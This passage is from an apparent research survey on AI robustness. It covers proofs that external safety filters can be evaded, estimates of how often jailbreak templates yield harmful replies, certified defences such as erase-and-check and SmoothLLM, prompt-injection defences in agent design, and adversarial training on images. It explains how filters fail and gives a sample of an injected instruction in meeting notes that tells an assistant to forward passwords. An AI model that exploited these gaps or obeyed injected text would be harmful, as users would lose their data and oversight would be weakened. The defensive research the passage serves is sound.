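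The theorem shows that some models defeat every fast filter, so the title of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstates the result. An earlier version of *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) conceded that the model in the proof may behave in a contrived way. Ball and colleagues argue that an external filter should work on any model, regardless of its internals, so one counterexample is enough.

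That is persuasive for a regulator who must judge a company's model without seeing its parameters. But a developer who trains both the model and the filter needs the filter to work on only that model, and the theorem does not settle whether it can. The contrived model is still an extreme case of a common problem, because a capable model can often follow instructions that a much smaller filter cannot understand.

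If the filter has as much computing power as the model, the theorem about prompts no longer applies. The developer then pays roughly twice as much for each reply, and Ball and colleagues ask who would align the filter. If a trustworthy filter of equal ability existed, they argue, people could use it instead of the model. They direct this argument at Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who proposed guarding AI agents with a "Scientist AI" that explains the world but pursues no goals. Bengio and colleagues accept that a guard must be as intelligent as the system it watches.

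The objection seems hasty. A filter only has to accept or reject, so a developer can train it for that one task and make it cautious. The attacker must also find a prompt that gets past both the filter and the model. But Ball and colleagues also proved that if a model and an attacker share a secret, even a filter much more powerful than the model may be unable to recognise prompts that use the secret.

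Filters on replies can examine what the model wrote, but Ball and colleagues proved that these filters can also fail, even with more computing power than the model, though only when the harm itself is hard to recognise. One of their examples is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They accept that a filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, so the result matters more for advice with hidden or delayed consequences than for a jailbreak that produces plainly forbidden instructions.

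### Measuring the chance of harmful text

A model that refuses a request may still have been fairly likely to comply. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, tried to measure this hidden probability. For a prompt *x*, they define harmful reachability as the total probability of all harmful continuations *y* that are *L* tokens long:

$$H_L(x)=\sum_{y\ \text{harmful}} p(y\mid x)$$

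Nobody can compute this sum exactly for a real model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 4 × 10^37 continuations of eight tokens. Kapoor and colleagues followed at most the two most likely tokens at each of eight steps, which leaves at most 256 continuations. They used a second language model to judge which of these were harmful. They counted the continuations they dropped as zero, so if the second model's judgments are correct, the estimate cannot exceed the true sum.

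The researchers tested four small open models on 100 harmful requests. When the models always chose the most likely next token, the attack success rate was zero for all four. When tokens were instead chosen at random according to their probabilities, the estimated probability of a harmful reply was 0.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.4% for each of two Qwen2.5 models and 21% for Mistral 7B. If a request has a 21% chance of a harmful reply, an attacker who repeats it ten times has about a 90% chance of getting at least one, without any special prompt.

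Eight tokens are about six words, so the judge must predict the rest of a reply from its beginning. To check the estimates, Kapoor and colleagues took 540 combinations of a request and a known jailbreak template, sampled 100 replies to each from every model, and had a different language model judge them. Combinations with higher estimates tended to produce more harmful replies, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73. The estimates are therefore useful for comparing prompts, but the exact percentages depend on the choice of judge.

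Kapoor and colleagues also recorded the highest estimated probability of harm that an attacker could reach for each request with 18 templates. It was 14% for Llama, 78% for Mistral and 91% for both Qwen models, even though the Qwen models had seemed about fifty times safer than Mistral on the plain requests. A low probability of harm without an attack is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker can achieve. This fits Wolf and colleagues' formula, in which a small α gives little protection if each sentence shifts the odds a lot.

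### From "a prompt exists" to "an attacker will find it"

A proof that some prompt makes a model fail does not show that anyone can find that prompt. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the prompt contains a password of 100 random tokens. A failing prompt exists, but someone who can only send prompts and read replies would have to guess among about 10^470 possibilities. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) likewise notes that some input can in principle produce any given output, but that finding it may take an infeasible amount of computation or information.

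Real models seem easier to attack than the password example because an attacker can make gradual progress. In the mixture that Wolf and colleagues describe, every well-chosen sentence improves the attacker's odds, so an attacker can keep what helps and discard the rest. The first search by Biggio and colleagues stalled on neural networks because it had no such signal of progress. Prompts that make a model misbehave need not be rare, either. Wolf and colleagues proved that most prompts from the ill-behaved source succeed at about twice the length given in their theorem, or at a greater length if sentences vary widely in their effect. An attacker cannot sample from that source directly, but the disagreeable copy was a good enough substitute in Wolf and colleagues' experiment.

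Attackers also have many ways to search for prompts. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists more than thirty kinds of jailbreak attack, many of them automated. Most need only the model's replies, and an attacker needs just one that works. So if a current model has prompts that make it fail, somebody will usually find one. This is because these searches succeed, which the existence proofs do not explain. If a new training method removed the signal that guides the search, such prompts might still exist but be very hard to find.

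Wolf and colleagues suggest that a limit on prompt length could in theory protect a well-aligned model, because the length in their theorem grows as α shrinks. But the theorem gives a sufficient length, and shorter prompts may work too. They estimated α at roughly 10^-8 to 10^-13 for the traits they studied, and β at 5 to 20. Even with β at 5, α would have to be far smaller, below about 10^-43, for the theorem's length to exceed a limit of 20 sentences. A user could also spread the text over several messages, although the guarantee then requires messages somewhat longer than the model's replies. A length limit also does little to stop someone from assembling harmful content from short, harmless requests.

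Removing dangerous knowledge from the model would help more. The ill-behaved source can produce only what the model has learned or can work out, so a prompt that stops a model from refusing to explain how to build a weapon does not give it the knowledge to do so. An input that produces a dangerous output is a threat only if an attacker can write that input without already knowing the answer. Removing knowledge protects only against harms that depend on rare knowledge, which does not include insulting someone or forwarding a private email to an attacker. A model that reasons well or can search the web may also recover some of the removed knowledge.

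## Guarantees that can be proved against a restricted attacker

Researchers can also prove that a defence works, as long as the attacker is restricted. They can guarantee that no sufficiently small change to a photograph will alter a classifier's answer, and they have proved similar results for attacks that add a few tokens to a prompt. Another kind of guarantee holds whatever the attacker writes, but it only limits what a fooled model can do.

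### A vote among noisy copies

Such a guarantee is hard to prove for an unmodified neural network. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for a common type of network, deciding whether any change within a given limit can alter the answer is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large network of that type. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by building a new classifier from the old one. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derives the exact size of the guarantee this gives.

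The method makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, and runs an ordinary classifier on all of them. The most common label is the final answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. If the classifier gives the winning label to a share *p* of all possible noisy copies, then no change to the picture can alter the final answer if its straight-line length is less than

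$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is how many standard deviations above the mean a point must be for a share *p* of a bell curve to lie below it. For *p* = 0.9 it is 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius *R* is about 0.64. The formula is for two classes, but it also works for more if all the losing labels are treated as one class.

An attacker who changes the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. In this example, the classifier gives the winning label to 90% of the cloud. The worst case for the defender is a flat boundary with the other 10% beyond it, directly in the attacker's path. That boundary lies 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the centre of the cloud. The attacker has to move the centre that far before half of the copies are on the wrong side. The argument needs no assumptions about the network, so it works for any size and type. Cohen and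 colleagues also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from *p* and σ alone.

Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, which left at most a 0.1% chance that the stated radius was too large. This took 110 seconds per photograph from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 categories. At that rate, 50,000 photographs would take over 1,500 hours on one graphics processor. To reduce this time, *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to predict the result of the vote.

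Labelling a picture without calculating a radius takes much less computation, and with 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds. But with so few copies, the vote was too close for the classifier to label 12% of the pictures. An attacker can exploit this with a change slightly shorter than *R*, which can make the vote so close that the classifier usually abstains.

### Certified accuracy on photographs

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and with a guaranteed radius of at least a stated size. Brau and colleagues point out that a confidently wrong answer can be just as stable as a correct one, so the measure counts only correct labels.

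In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%. More noise gives larger radii but makes the copies harder to recognise. Researchers have since improved these figures by using a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to remove most of the noise before classification. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) also trained the classifier to cope with the diffusion model's worst mistakes. They reached a certified accuracy of 74% at the same radius, with a clean accuracy of 79%, but they tested only 100 ImageNet photographs, so the true figures could differ by several points.

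A network with a limited slope gives a guarantee without sampling. Suppose that changing the input by some distance never changes the network's list of scores by more than that distance. If the winning class leads by 0.6, no input change shorter than 0.6/√2, or about 0.42, can change the answer. A single run of the network gives this distance. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built such networks with up to two billion parameters and reported the best results so far for this method.

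| Pictures | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% | Limited slope (Hu and colleagues) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% | Limited slope (Hu and colleagues) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 75.2% | 62.8% | Noisy vote (Hedayatnia and colleagues) |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 79% | 74% | Noisy vote (Hedayatnia and colleagues) |
| ImageNet | 1 | 79% | 64% | Noisy vote (Hedayatnia and colleagues) |
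| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | Limited slope (Hu and colleagues) |
| ImageNet | 3 | 68% | 29% | Noisy vote (Hedayatnia and colleagues) |

These radii are small. A change of length 1 could alter 1,000 pixels of an ImageNet photograph by 8 brightness steps each, or every pixel by less than one step. Cropping a photograph or shifting it sideways by one pixel usually changes it by much more. The guarantees therefore cover hardly any of the changes available to someone who only has to keep a picture recognisable, like the pirate streaming a boxing match.

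They also fall short of the usual attack limit in image research. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who may shift every pixel value by 8/255 can make a change of length 1.74. Methods designed for that limit certify only about 35% of the pictures, with a clean accuracy of around 50%, according to *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025). Bartoldson and colleagues' best model got 74% right under attack, though without a guarantee. The proofs account for very little of this gap, since one of the certified networks got 35.7% of the pictures right under attack and the proof covered 35.3%. The gap comes mainly from training a network to be easy to certify.

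The programs that calculate guarantees can also contain mistakes. Brau and colleagues describe one that certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, but researchers found more adversarial examples within that radius than a valid guarantee would allow. Rounding can cause errors because the proofs assume exact numbers. Some programs also use a shortcut that can underestimate a network's slope and so overestimate the radius.

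### Robustness to most changes

Probabilistic robustness is a weaker aim. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the probability that a model's answer stays correct when a random change drawn from a stated distribution alters the input. Like Robey's relaxed definition, it suits random disturbances better than deliberate attacks. A model that is 99.9% robust in this sense may still have adversarial examples around every input, and an attacker who tries a thousand random changes has about a 63% chance of finding one.

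Zhang and colleagues compared 13 training methods on 229 image models. In most cases, adversarial training improved robustness to random changes (probabilistic robustness) more than methods designed for that purpose did. It also improved worst-case robustness. The specialised methods kept accuracy on unaltered images higher, but their models were less robust to attack.

Randomised smoothing uses a vote to turn the ordinary classifier's probabilistic robustness under heavy noise into a stronger property, a guarantee against every change below a much smaller size. The share *p* in its formula measures that probabilistic robustness if the winning label is correct. For a CIFAR-10 picture and σ = 0.5, the noise has a typical length of about 28, more than forty times the guaranteed radius of 0.64.

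### Erasing what an attacker may have added

Nobody can add a tiny amount of noise to a word, so guarantees for text usually count added or changed tokens instead of measuring distances between pixel values. Limiting the slope is also difficult in language models because attention, the central operation in a transformer, has no maximum slope. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer that this method has certified at radii comparable to those of other image networks.

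Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, found a simpler way to protect a safeguard classifier. An attacker might take a request that the classifier would block and append up to 20 tokens of gibberish to get it through. Their method, erase-and-check, runs the classifier on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, and so on until 20 tokens have been removed. It blocks the prompt if the classifier labels any of these 21 versions harmful. One of them is the original request, which the classifier blocks, so no suffix of up to 20 tokens can work. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the 21 checks cover about 10^94 possible suffixes.

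The number of checks grows quickly if the attacker may add tokens anywhere in the prompt, not only at the end. For a prompt of 100 tokens, up to 20 of them added, there are about 1,800 shortened versions to screen if the added tokens form a single block, and about 7 × 10^20 if they can be scattered. In tests of scattered tokens, the small classifier DistilBERT took 0.3 seconds per prompt to cover two added tokens, 4.6 seconds for four and 28 seconds for six. A faster version for suffixes, which screened a random 30% of the shortened prompts, caught more than 90% of attacked prompts but gives no guarantee.

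Erase-and-check also inherits its classifier's mistakes. Llama 2, used as the classifier, recognised 92% of 520 openly harmful requests. The method is therefore certain to block those requests, whatever suffix an attacker adds within the limit, but it guarantees nothing about the other 8%. DistilBERT, which Kumar and colleagues trained for the task, recognised all 120 requests in its test. Those requests came from the same collection as its training examples, so the perfect score is weak evidence about requests phrased in other ways. Without the erasing step, an attack that added only 12 tokens got every harmful prompt past DistilBERT.

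Each extra check also adds a chance of blocking a harmless prompt. Llama 2 still passed 97% of harmless prompts when the method erased up to 20 tokens from the end. Its accuracy fell faster when the method erased blocks from anywhere in the prompt, and Kumar and colleagues tested that version only up to 12 tokens.

### Newer guarantees for language models

SmoothLLM applies the vote among noisy copies to prompts by changing random characters in several copies of a prompt and combining the model's replies. Its original guarantee assumed that a jailbreak always fails once at least *k* characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds, because the success rate falls gradually as more characters change. The paper instead assumes that the jailbreak fails with at least a certain probability after that many changes, and sets that probability from measurements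 on known attacks. This assumption is more realistic, but a new kind of attack might not meet it.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that deletes random parts of the user's text and trains the model to cope with the gaps. The defense decides whether to refuse by majority vote over many shortened copies. If an attacker changes only a few tokens, many of the copies contain none of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each copy keeps 10 tokens out of 100. Five changed tokens then affect about 42% of the copies, which is too few to overturn a refusal with 95% of the vote. Twenty changed tokens affect about 90%, which is enough to overturn even a unanimous vote. Keeping fewer tokens would help, but the model would have less text from which to work out what the user wants.

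Cheng and colleagues reduced the success rate of one family of automated attacks on Llama 3 from 84.2% to 1.2%. The model scored 94.1% on harmless requests with their defence, compared with 74.3% for an earlier type of defence that changes characters. The 1.2% was measured against particular attacks, so it does not show how often the guarantee applies.

All these guarantees for prompts depend on the attack being small or confined to one place. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) explains that when it isn't, the guarantee no longer applies, leaving only the model's own protection. An attacker who retells a request as a story or translates it into another language changes almost every token. A limit of 20 tokens therefore leaves out most of the attacks available in ordinary jailbreaks, where the user may write the whole prompt. The limit is more realistic when an attacker has to keep most of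 a text fixed.

### Limiting what a fooled model can do

In a prompt injection, the attacker and the user are different people, so a developer can let the user, but not the attacker, decide what happens. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) argues that careful design may keep a system secure even if its language model remains vulnerable.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the notes from Monday's meeting to Anna. A model that sees only this request writes a short program: open the notes, find Anna's address in the user's contacts, and send her the notes. Ordinary software then runs the program. The notes may contain a hidden instruction to forward the user's passwords, but nothing in them can add a step to the program. This guarantee limits the attacker's influence over the assistant's actions, and it holds for any text an attacker could write,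 so it is much broader than a guarantee about 20 tokens.

The attacker can still influence the data that the program handles. If the program has to take Anna's address from the notes, hidden text can supply the attacker's address instead, and the program will send the notes there. *AgentArmor* (2025) points out that separating planning from execution leaves this gap. Information-flow control can close it by labeling each piece of data with its origin and enforcing rules, such as never sending private data to an address found in an untrusted document. Somebody has to write those rules, and strict ones will also block some things the user wants.

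Other attacks do not need to change any action. If a user asks for a summary of a web page, hidden text on the page can make the model write a misleading one, and the program will deliver it as planned. The design also does little against jailbreaks, because the attacker is then the user, whose request determines the program.

Planning everything in advance makes an assistant less flexible, which *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes as a tradeoff for firmer security boundaries. For example, an assistant looking for the cause of a software fault cannot choose its next step until it has read the last result. Some users also want an assistant to carry out the instructions in an email, and AgentArmor's review found that separating planning from execution cannot handle such requests.

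*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) accepts that a model or a person will still have to make some security decisions, but the model has to resist manipulation only on narrow, well-defined tasks instead of on any task and any text. That seems a much more realistic goal than full robustness. However, the paper warns that existing benchmarks can make such systems look safer and more useful than they are.

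## Experiments with image classifiers under a pixel limit

Image classifiers can be hard to fool even without a guarantee of robustness. On CIFAR-10, with the usual limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel, the best uncertified classifiers withstand the strongest standard attacks on about 75% of the pictures, more than twice the share that certified methods cover. Work on image classifiers is the longest-running test of whether a developer can beat a restricted adversary. CIFAR-10 has only ten kinds of picture, and the attacker has white-box access.

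### Training against the worst case

Nearly all the progress has come from adversarial training. The version that Mądry and colleagues introduced in 2017 approximates their min-max formula by alternating between attacking a batch of training pictures and adjusting the network to classify the attacked pictures correctly.

The attack on each picture starts from a random point within the limit. An algorithm calculates the gradient of the loss, which shows for every pixel value whether raising it would make the network's answer better or worse. It then moves each value by a small fixed step in the harmful direction. If this takes a value further than ε from the original, the algorithm moves it back to the edge of the permitted range. In symbols, one step is

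$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\bigl(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y; \theta))\bigr)$$

where α is the step size and Π is the operation that moves values back inside the limit. Researchers call the method projected gradient descent, although the search climbs towards a higher loss.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2. If a pixel value was originally 120, the attack can set it anywhere from 112 to 128. From a random starting value of 115, six steps up might bring it to 127, and the limit would then hold the seventh to 128. The attack adjusts all 3,072 values at once, and any of them can change direction between steps. The developer then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce its loss on the attacked pictures, which keep their original labels.

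The developer has to recompute the attack throughout training because each adjustment to the network changes which pictures fool it. If the developer made the attacked pictures only once, at the start, the network could learn those pictures and remain vulnerable to new ones.

The attack used in training also has to be strong enough. Goodfellow and colleagues' earlier method takes a single large step, which requires much less computation, but a network can learn to defeat that one step without becoming robust to other attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that networks trained on one-step attacks had a robust accuracy of 62% at a limit of 4/255. At 8/255, networks trained in the same way still got 85% of ordinary pictures right, but a stronger attack reduced their accuracy to zero.

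Mądry and colleagues' network classified 87.3% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same network trained in the ordinary way. The first network's accuracy was 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty, so testing it only with the one-step attack would have overstated its robustness by about ten percentage points. When the researchers trained very small networks against the full attack, the networks gave every picture the same label, although they could learn to classify ordinary pictures.

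To check whether a better search would find many more mistakes, Mądry and colleagues attacked individual pictures from 100,000 random starting points. The searches ended in different places but at nearly the same loss, with no outliers. The team conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better, and concluded that robust networks might be "within current reach". The conjecture has held up better than this conclusion. Three years later, a much stronger set of attacks reduced the robust accuracy of their released network only from 47% to 44%.

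### Choosing between accuracy and robustness

Adversarial training in this form gives the developer no direct control over how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced a method called TRADES that provides it. They split a classifier's errors under attack into pictures it already gets wrong and pictures it gets right but that lie close enough to a boundary between classes for an attacker to push them across. TRADES has a separate term for each:

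$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,L(f(x),\,y)\;+\;\beta\,\max_{\delta\in S} L(f(x),\,f(x+\delta))\Bigr]$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the network's output for the original picture. The first term penalises wrong answers on ordinary pictures. The second penalises any difference between the network's answers before and after the attack, whether or not the original answer was right. The weight β sets the balance between the two terms, and setting it to zero gives ordinary training. If β is very large, the loss is lowest when the network gives every picture the same label, since no attack can then change the answer.

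On CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7% and reduced clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0%. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by only 6 more points and reduced clean accuracy by another 5. On handwritten digits, raising β from 0.1 to 5 reduced clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. These results fit the proof by Tsipras and colleagues that accuracy and robustness conflict on some distributions, but they don't show that the conflict is unavoidable on photographs, since a better method might improve both.

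The second term in TRADES does not use the correct label, so developers can apply it to unlabelled pictures. This is useful because CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, and Schmidt and colleagues had proved that robustness can require many more examples than accuracy does.

### A common test

By 2020, researchers had published many defences and broken many of them, so it was hard to tell which results to trust. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced some of the unreliable results to projected gradient descent. Its result depends on the step size, which the tester must choose. It can also stall if a network is extremely confident, because the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. On one such network, a search using the usual loss left accuracy at 79.7%, hardly below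 the clean accuracy of 81.3%, while better attacks reduced it to 40.2%.

Their solution, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn, each on the pictures that the previous ones failed to get misclassified. The first two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size, and one of them uses a loss that extreme confidence does not affect. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth makes random changes and keeps those that help, using only the network's output scores, so it still works when gradients are useless. A picture counts as correct only if all four attacks fail. Several attacks are needed because a defence can stop one completely and fail against another. For example, one network got 89.5% of pictures right against the first attack and none against the second.

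Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published networks without adapting it to any of them. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. Several networks that had supposedly set records were less robust than the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues. For well-tested networks, the choice of attack matters much less. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), AutoAttack typically reduced the accuracy of robust ImageNet classifiers by only two to six points more than a 100-step search did.

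*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard of the same name, which uses AutoAttack as its standard test. The organisers run the test themselves and lower a defence's listed robustness if anyone finds a better attack. They exclude defences that give no useful gradient, behave randomly, or solve an optimisation problem for each picture. They think such defences often make attacks harder to carry out without making the network much more robust, and that no standard test for them is reliable.

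Even within these rules, AutoAttack can miss some of a network's mistakes. For one network with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, AutoAttack measured 18.5%, and repeating the random attack 30 times reduced that to 7.4%. AutoAttack now warns users when the random attack succeeds on many pictures on which the gradient attacks failed. This should rarely happen, since the random attack uses less information.

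*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that the test is unrealistically severe. At 8/255, even simple programs can detect nearly all of the pictures AutoAttack alters, so a real system could reject them. But AutoAttack isn't designed to avoid detection. An attacker who knew about the detector would try to fool both it and the classifier, so a high detection rate against AutoAttack is little evidence of how well the two would work together against such an attacker.

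### Robust accuracy since 2017

The common test lets researchers compare networks from different years. The table shows several of the main steps on CIFAR-10 at a pixel limit of about 8/255, all measured with AutoAttack or slightly stronger attacks.

| Year | Main change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Projected gradient descent (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1% | 44.0% |
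| 2019 | TRADES (Zhang and colleagues) | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled pictures | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2021 | Larger network, extra pictures and more varied training data | 92.2% | 66.6% |
| 2024 | 500 million training samples, mostly synthetic (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| 2024 | Network of the same design, adjusted after training | 93.6% | 75.3% |

Robust accuracy rose by about 22 points in the first four years and by 9 in the next three. Clean accuracy also rose, so the later networks did not become more robust by giving up more accuracy. The basic method changed little. When Croce and colleagues reviewed the leaderboard in 2021, the best networks still used variants of adversarial training by projected gradient descent, with additions such as extra data and averaging the network's parameters over training.

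The exact figures for the final entry, from 2024, are 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy. That model was still the best in July 2026, when Bunzel compiled *VanillaBench* from RobustBench's results. RobustBench had listed no model newer than 2024 by then.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) has since reported a robust accuracy of 76.6%, give or take 0.8 points, without adversarial training. The figure isn't comparable with the record, because the defence behaves randomly and needs a different version of AutoAttack. This version averages the gradient over 20 runs to cancel out the randomness, which Croce and colleagues warn may not be enough. Random defences in general also warrant caution. Croce and Hein ran nine tests on six randomised networks, testing some at two limits. Robust accuracy was lower than reported in every test, and by more than 10 points in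 seven. The new result will be much more convincing if the defence survives attacks designed specifically to break it.

### What more computation can buy

In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether CIFAR-10 remained unsolved only because nobody had trained a large enough network on enough pictures. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million pictures. CIFAR-10 is far too small for this, so they used image generators to make new pictures of the same ten kinds. They made seven sets of varying quality to measure the effect of quality too.

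They then fitted formulas to the results of more than 200 training runs. In the simplest case, where the synthetic pictures are as good as real ones, the loss under attack is

$$\frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants estimated from the runs. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow. *E* is the loss that would remain even if both were infinitely large. Worse pictures increase *E*, so more of them cannot fully make up for poor quality.

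The formulas helped in designing better networks. They showed that the previous record holder was too large for the computation used to train it. A network less than a third of its size, trained on more pictures with the same computation, raised robust accuracy by about a point, to 71.6%. More computation then produced the 73.7% in the table, about 3 points above the earlier record.

Bartoldson and colleagues forecast that with further scaling, robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic pictures. They estimate that humans reach about the same level. Getting close to it would take about 10^30 operations, hundreds of millions of times the computation they used for their best network. That would take 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of the time about 3,000 years. Training needs so much computation partly because every picture is attacked.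 With ten attack steps per picture, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

An estimate so far beyond the data can easily be wrong by a large factor. It also applies only if researchers keep using the same kind of network and training method, and Bartoldson and colleagues call for better ones. The current record gives their view a little support. It was set by a technique that modifies a network after training, which beat their best result by 1.6 points with a network of the same design. The forecast is good evidence that scaling alone won't solve the problem, but little evidence of what a new method could achieve.

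### When the attack changes the picture

A ceiling of 90% would also make sense if some attacked pictures no longer had a correct label. To test this, Bartoldson and colleagues asked three people and GPT-4 to label the 2,629 test pictures, out of 10,000, that their best network got wrong under attack. The people got about 64% right on average, and GPT-4 got 44%. If people also labeled all the remaining pictures correctly, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.5%, close to the forecast ceiling. The conclusion that people fail on about 10% of attacked pictures is based on this calculation.

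The study is small, and all three people belonged to the research team. They also mislabelled more than a tenth of the same pictures before the attack, so the attack does not explain all their mistakes. A separate count by Bartoldson and colleagues gives a somewhat lower figure. They treated a picture as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures, or 7% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people made the same mistake, because the attack had turned the picture into a convincing image of something else. Most of the others no longer showed anything clearly.

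The limit of 8/255 was meant to rule this out, and for ordinary networks it usually does, because an attacker can exploit patterns that people barely notice. A robust network ignores many of those patterns, so the attacker has to change features that people use too. Earlier experiments that Bartoldson and colleagues cite found that pictures designed to fool robust networks fooled people more easily. The standard test therefore gets less fair as networks become more robust.

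Removing the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimate for people from 90.5% to 96.5%. So invalid pictures explain some of the network's apparent failures, but it still trails people by 17 points. The comparison favors people, since the attacks were designed to fool the network, not the human raters.

### The price in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually compare them with other robust networks, which hides how much accuracy a network loses when it is made robust. Bunzel compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary ones in four settings. One setting limits the size of the whole change, measured as straight-line distance, instead of the change to each pixel value. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 kinds of picture. The table shows the average gaps in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

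| Setting | Robust models | Best robust accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to ordinary model of matched design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, length 0.5 | 20 | 87.3% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 75.3% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 62.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 44.8% | 29.5 | 17.5 |

The larger gap matters to a company deciding whether to use a robust model, because it shows how much accuracy the company would give up compared with the best alternative. But the best ordinary models often have newer designs, and some were trained on enormous collections of extra pictures. On CIFAR-100, the best ordinary model scores 96%, while an ordinary model of a design common among the robust ones scores only 81%, so much of the 29.5-point gap has nothing to do with robustness. Comparing models of the same design better isolates the accuracy lost to adversarial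 training.

For 94 of the 184 models he could match, Bunzel used an ordinary model of similar design because no result had been published for one of exactly the same design. With exact matches only, the average gap on CIFAR-100 falls from 17.5 to 14.0 points, while the other average gaps change by half a point or less. Differences in training data can make the gap look too small. About a quarter of the robust models in the two CIFAR settings at 8/255 used extra data, which may have raised their clean accuracy, and their ordinary counterparts did not necessarily use extra data too.

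The most robust CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy of 93.6%, which is 5.9 points below the best ordinary model (99.5%) and 1.7 points below an ordinary model of similar design (95.3%). Because the similar model is only an approximate match, the true loss of accuracy from making a model robust may be greater than 1.7 points.

The gap has narrowed most clearly on ImageNet. In 2019, the average robust model had a clean accuracy of 62.6%, 25 points below the best ordinary model. By 2024, the average was 77.4% and the gap was about 14 points. It shrank mostly because robust models improved, but also because the record for ordinary models had stayed at 91.0% since 2022. On CIFAR-10, the gap grew to 15 points in 2020, fell to 6 in 2023 and rose to 8 in 2024. The 2024 gap was no smaller than the one in 2018, but the 2018 figure appears to come only from the network of Mądry and colleagues, and ordinary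 models had improved a great deal by 2024. Yearly averages also depend on which models researchers happened to submit, so small changes mean little.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust system that comes closest to the accuracy of the best ordinary model trails it by 4.3 points. This system combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, which suggests that some of the lost accuracy can be recovered without retraining the robust network.

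### From small pictures to language

The results on CIFAR-10 show that a developer can make a model much more robust against a restricted adversary. An attacker with full access can fool an ordinary network on almost every picture, but the best robust network still gets three quarters of them right. Even after years of work on tiny pictures, with a precise limit and an agreed test, that network is well short of human performance, and further still from the perfect robustness that solving the min-max formula could in principle provide.

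A robust accuracy of 75% also gives less protection than it seems to, because it applies to an attacker who must use a particular picture. If the attacker needs only one mislabelled picture and tries ten at random, the network will get at least one wrong about 94% of the time. People who attack chatbots are usually in this stronger position, because they can rephrase a request as often as they like.

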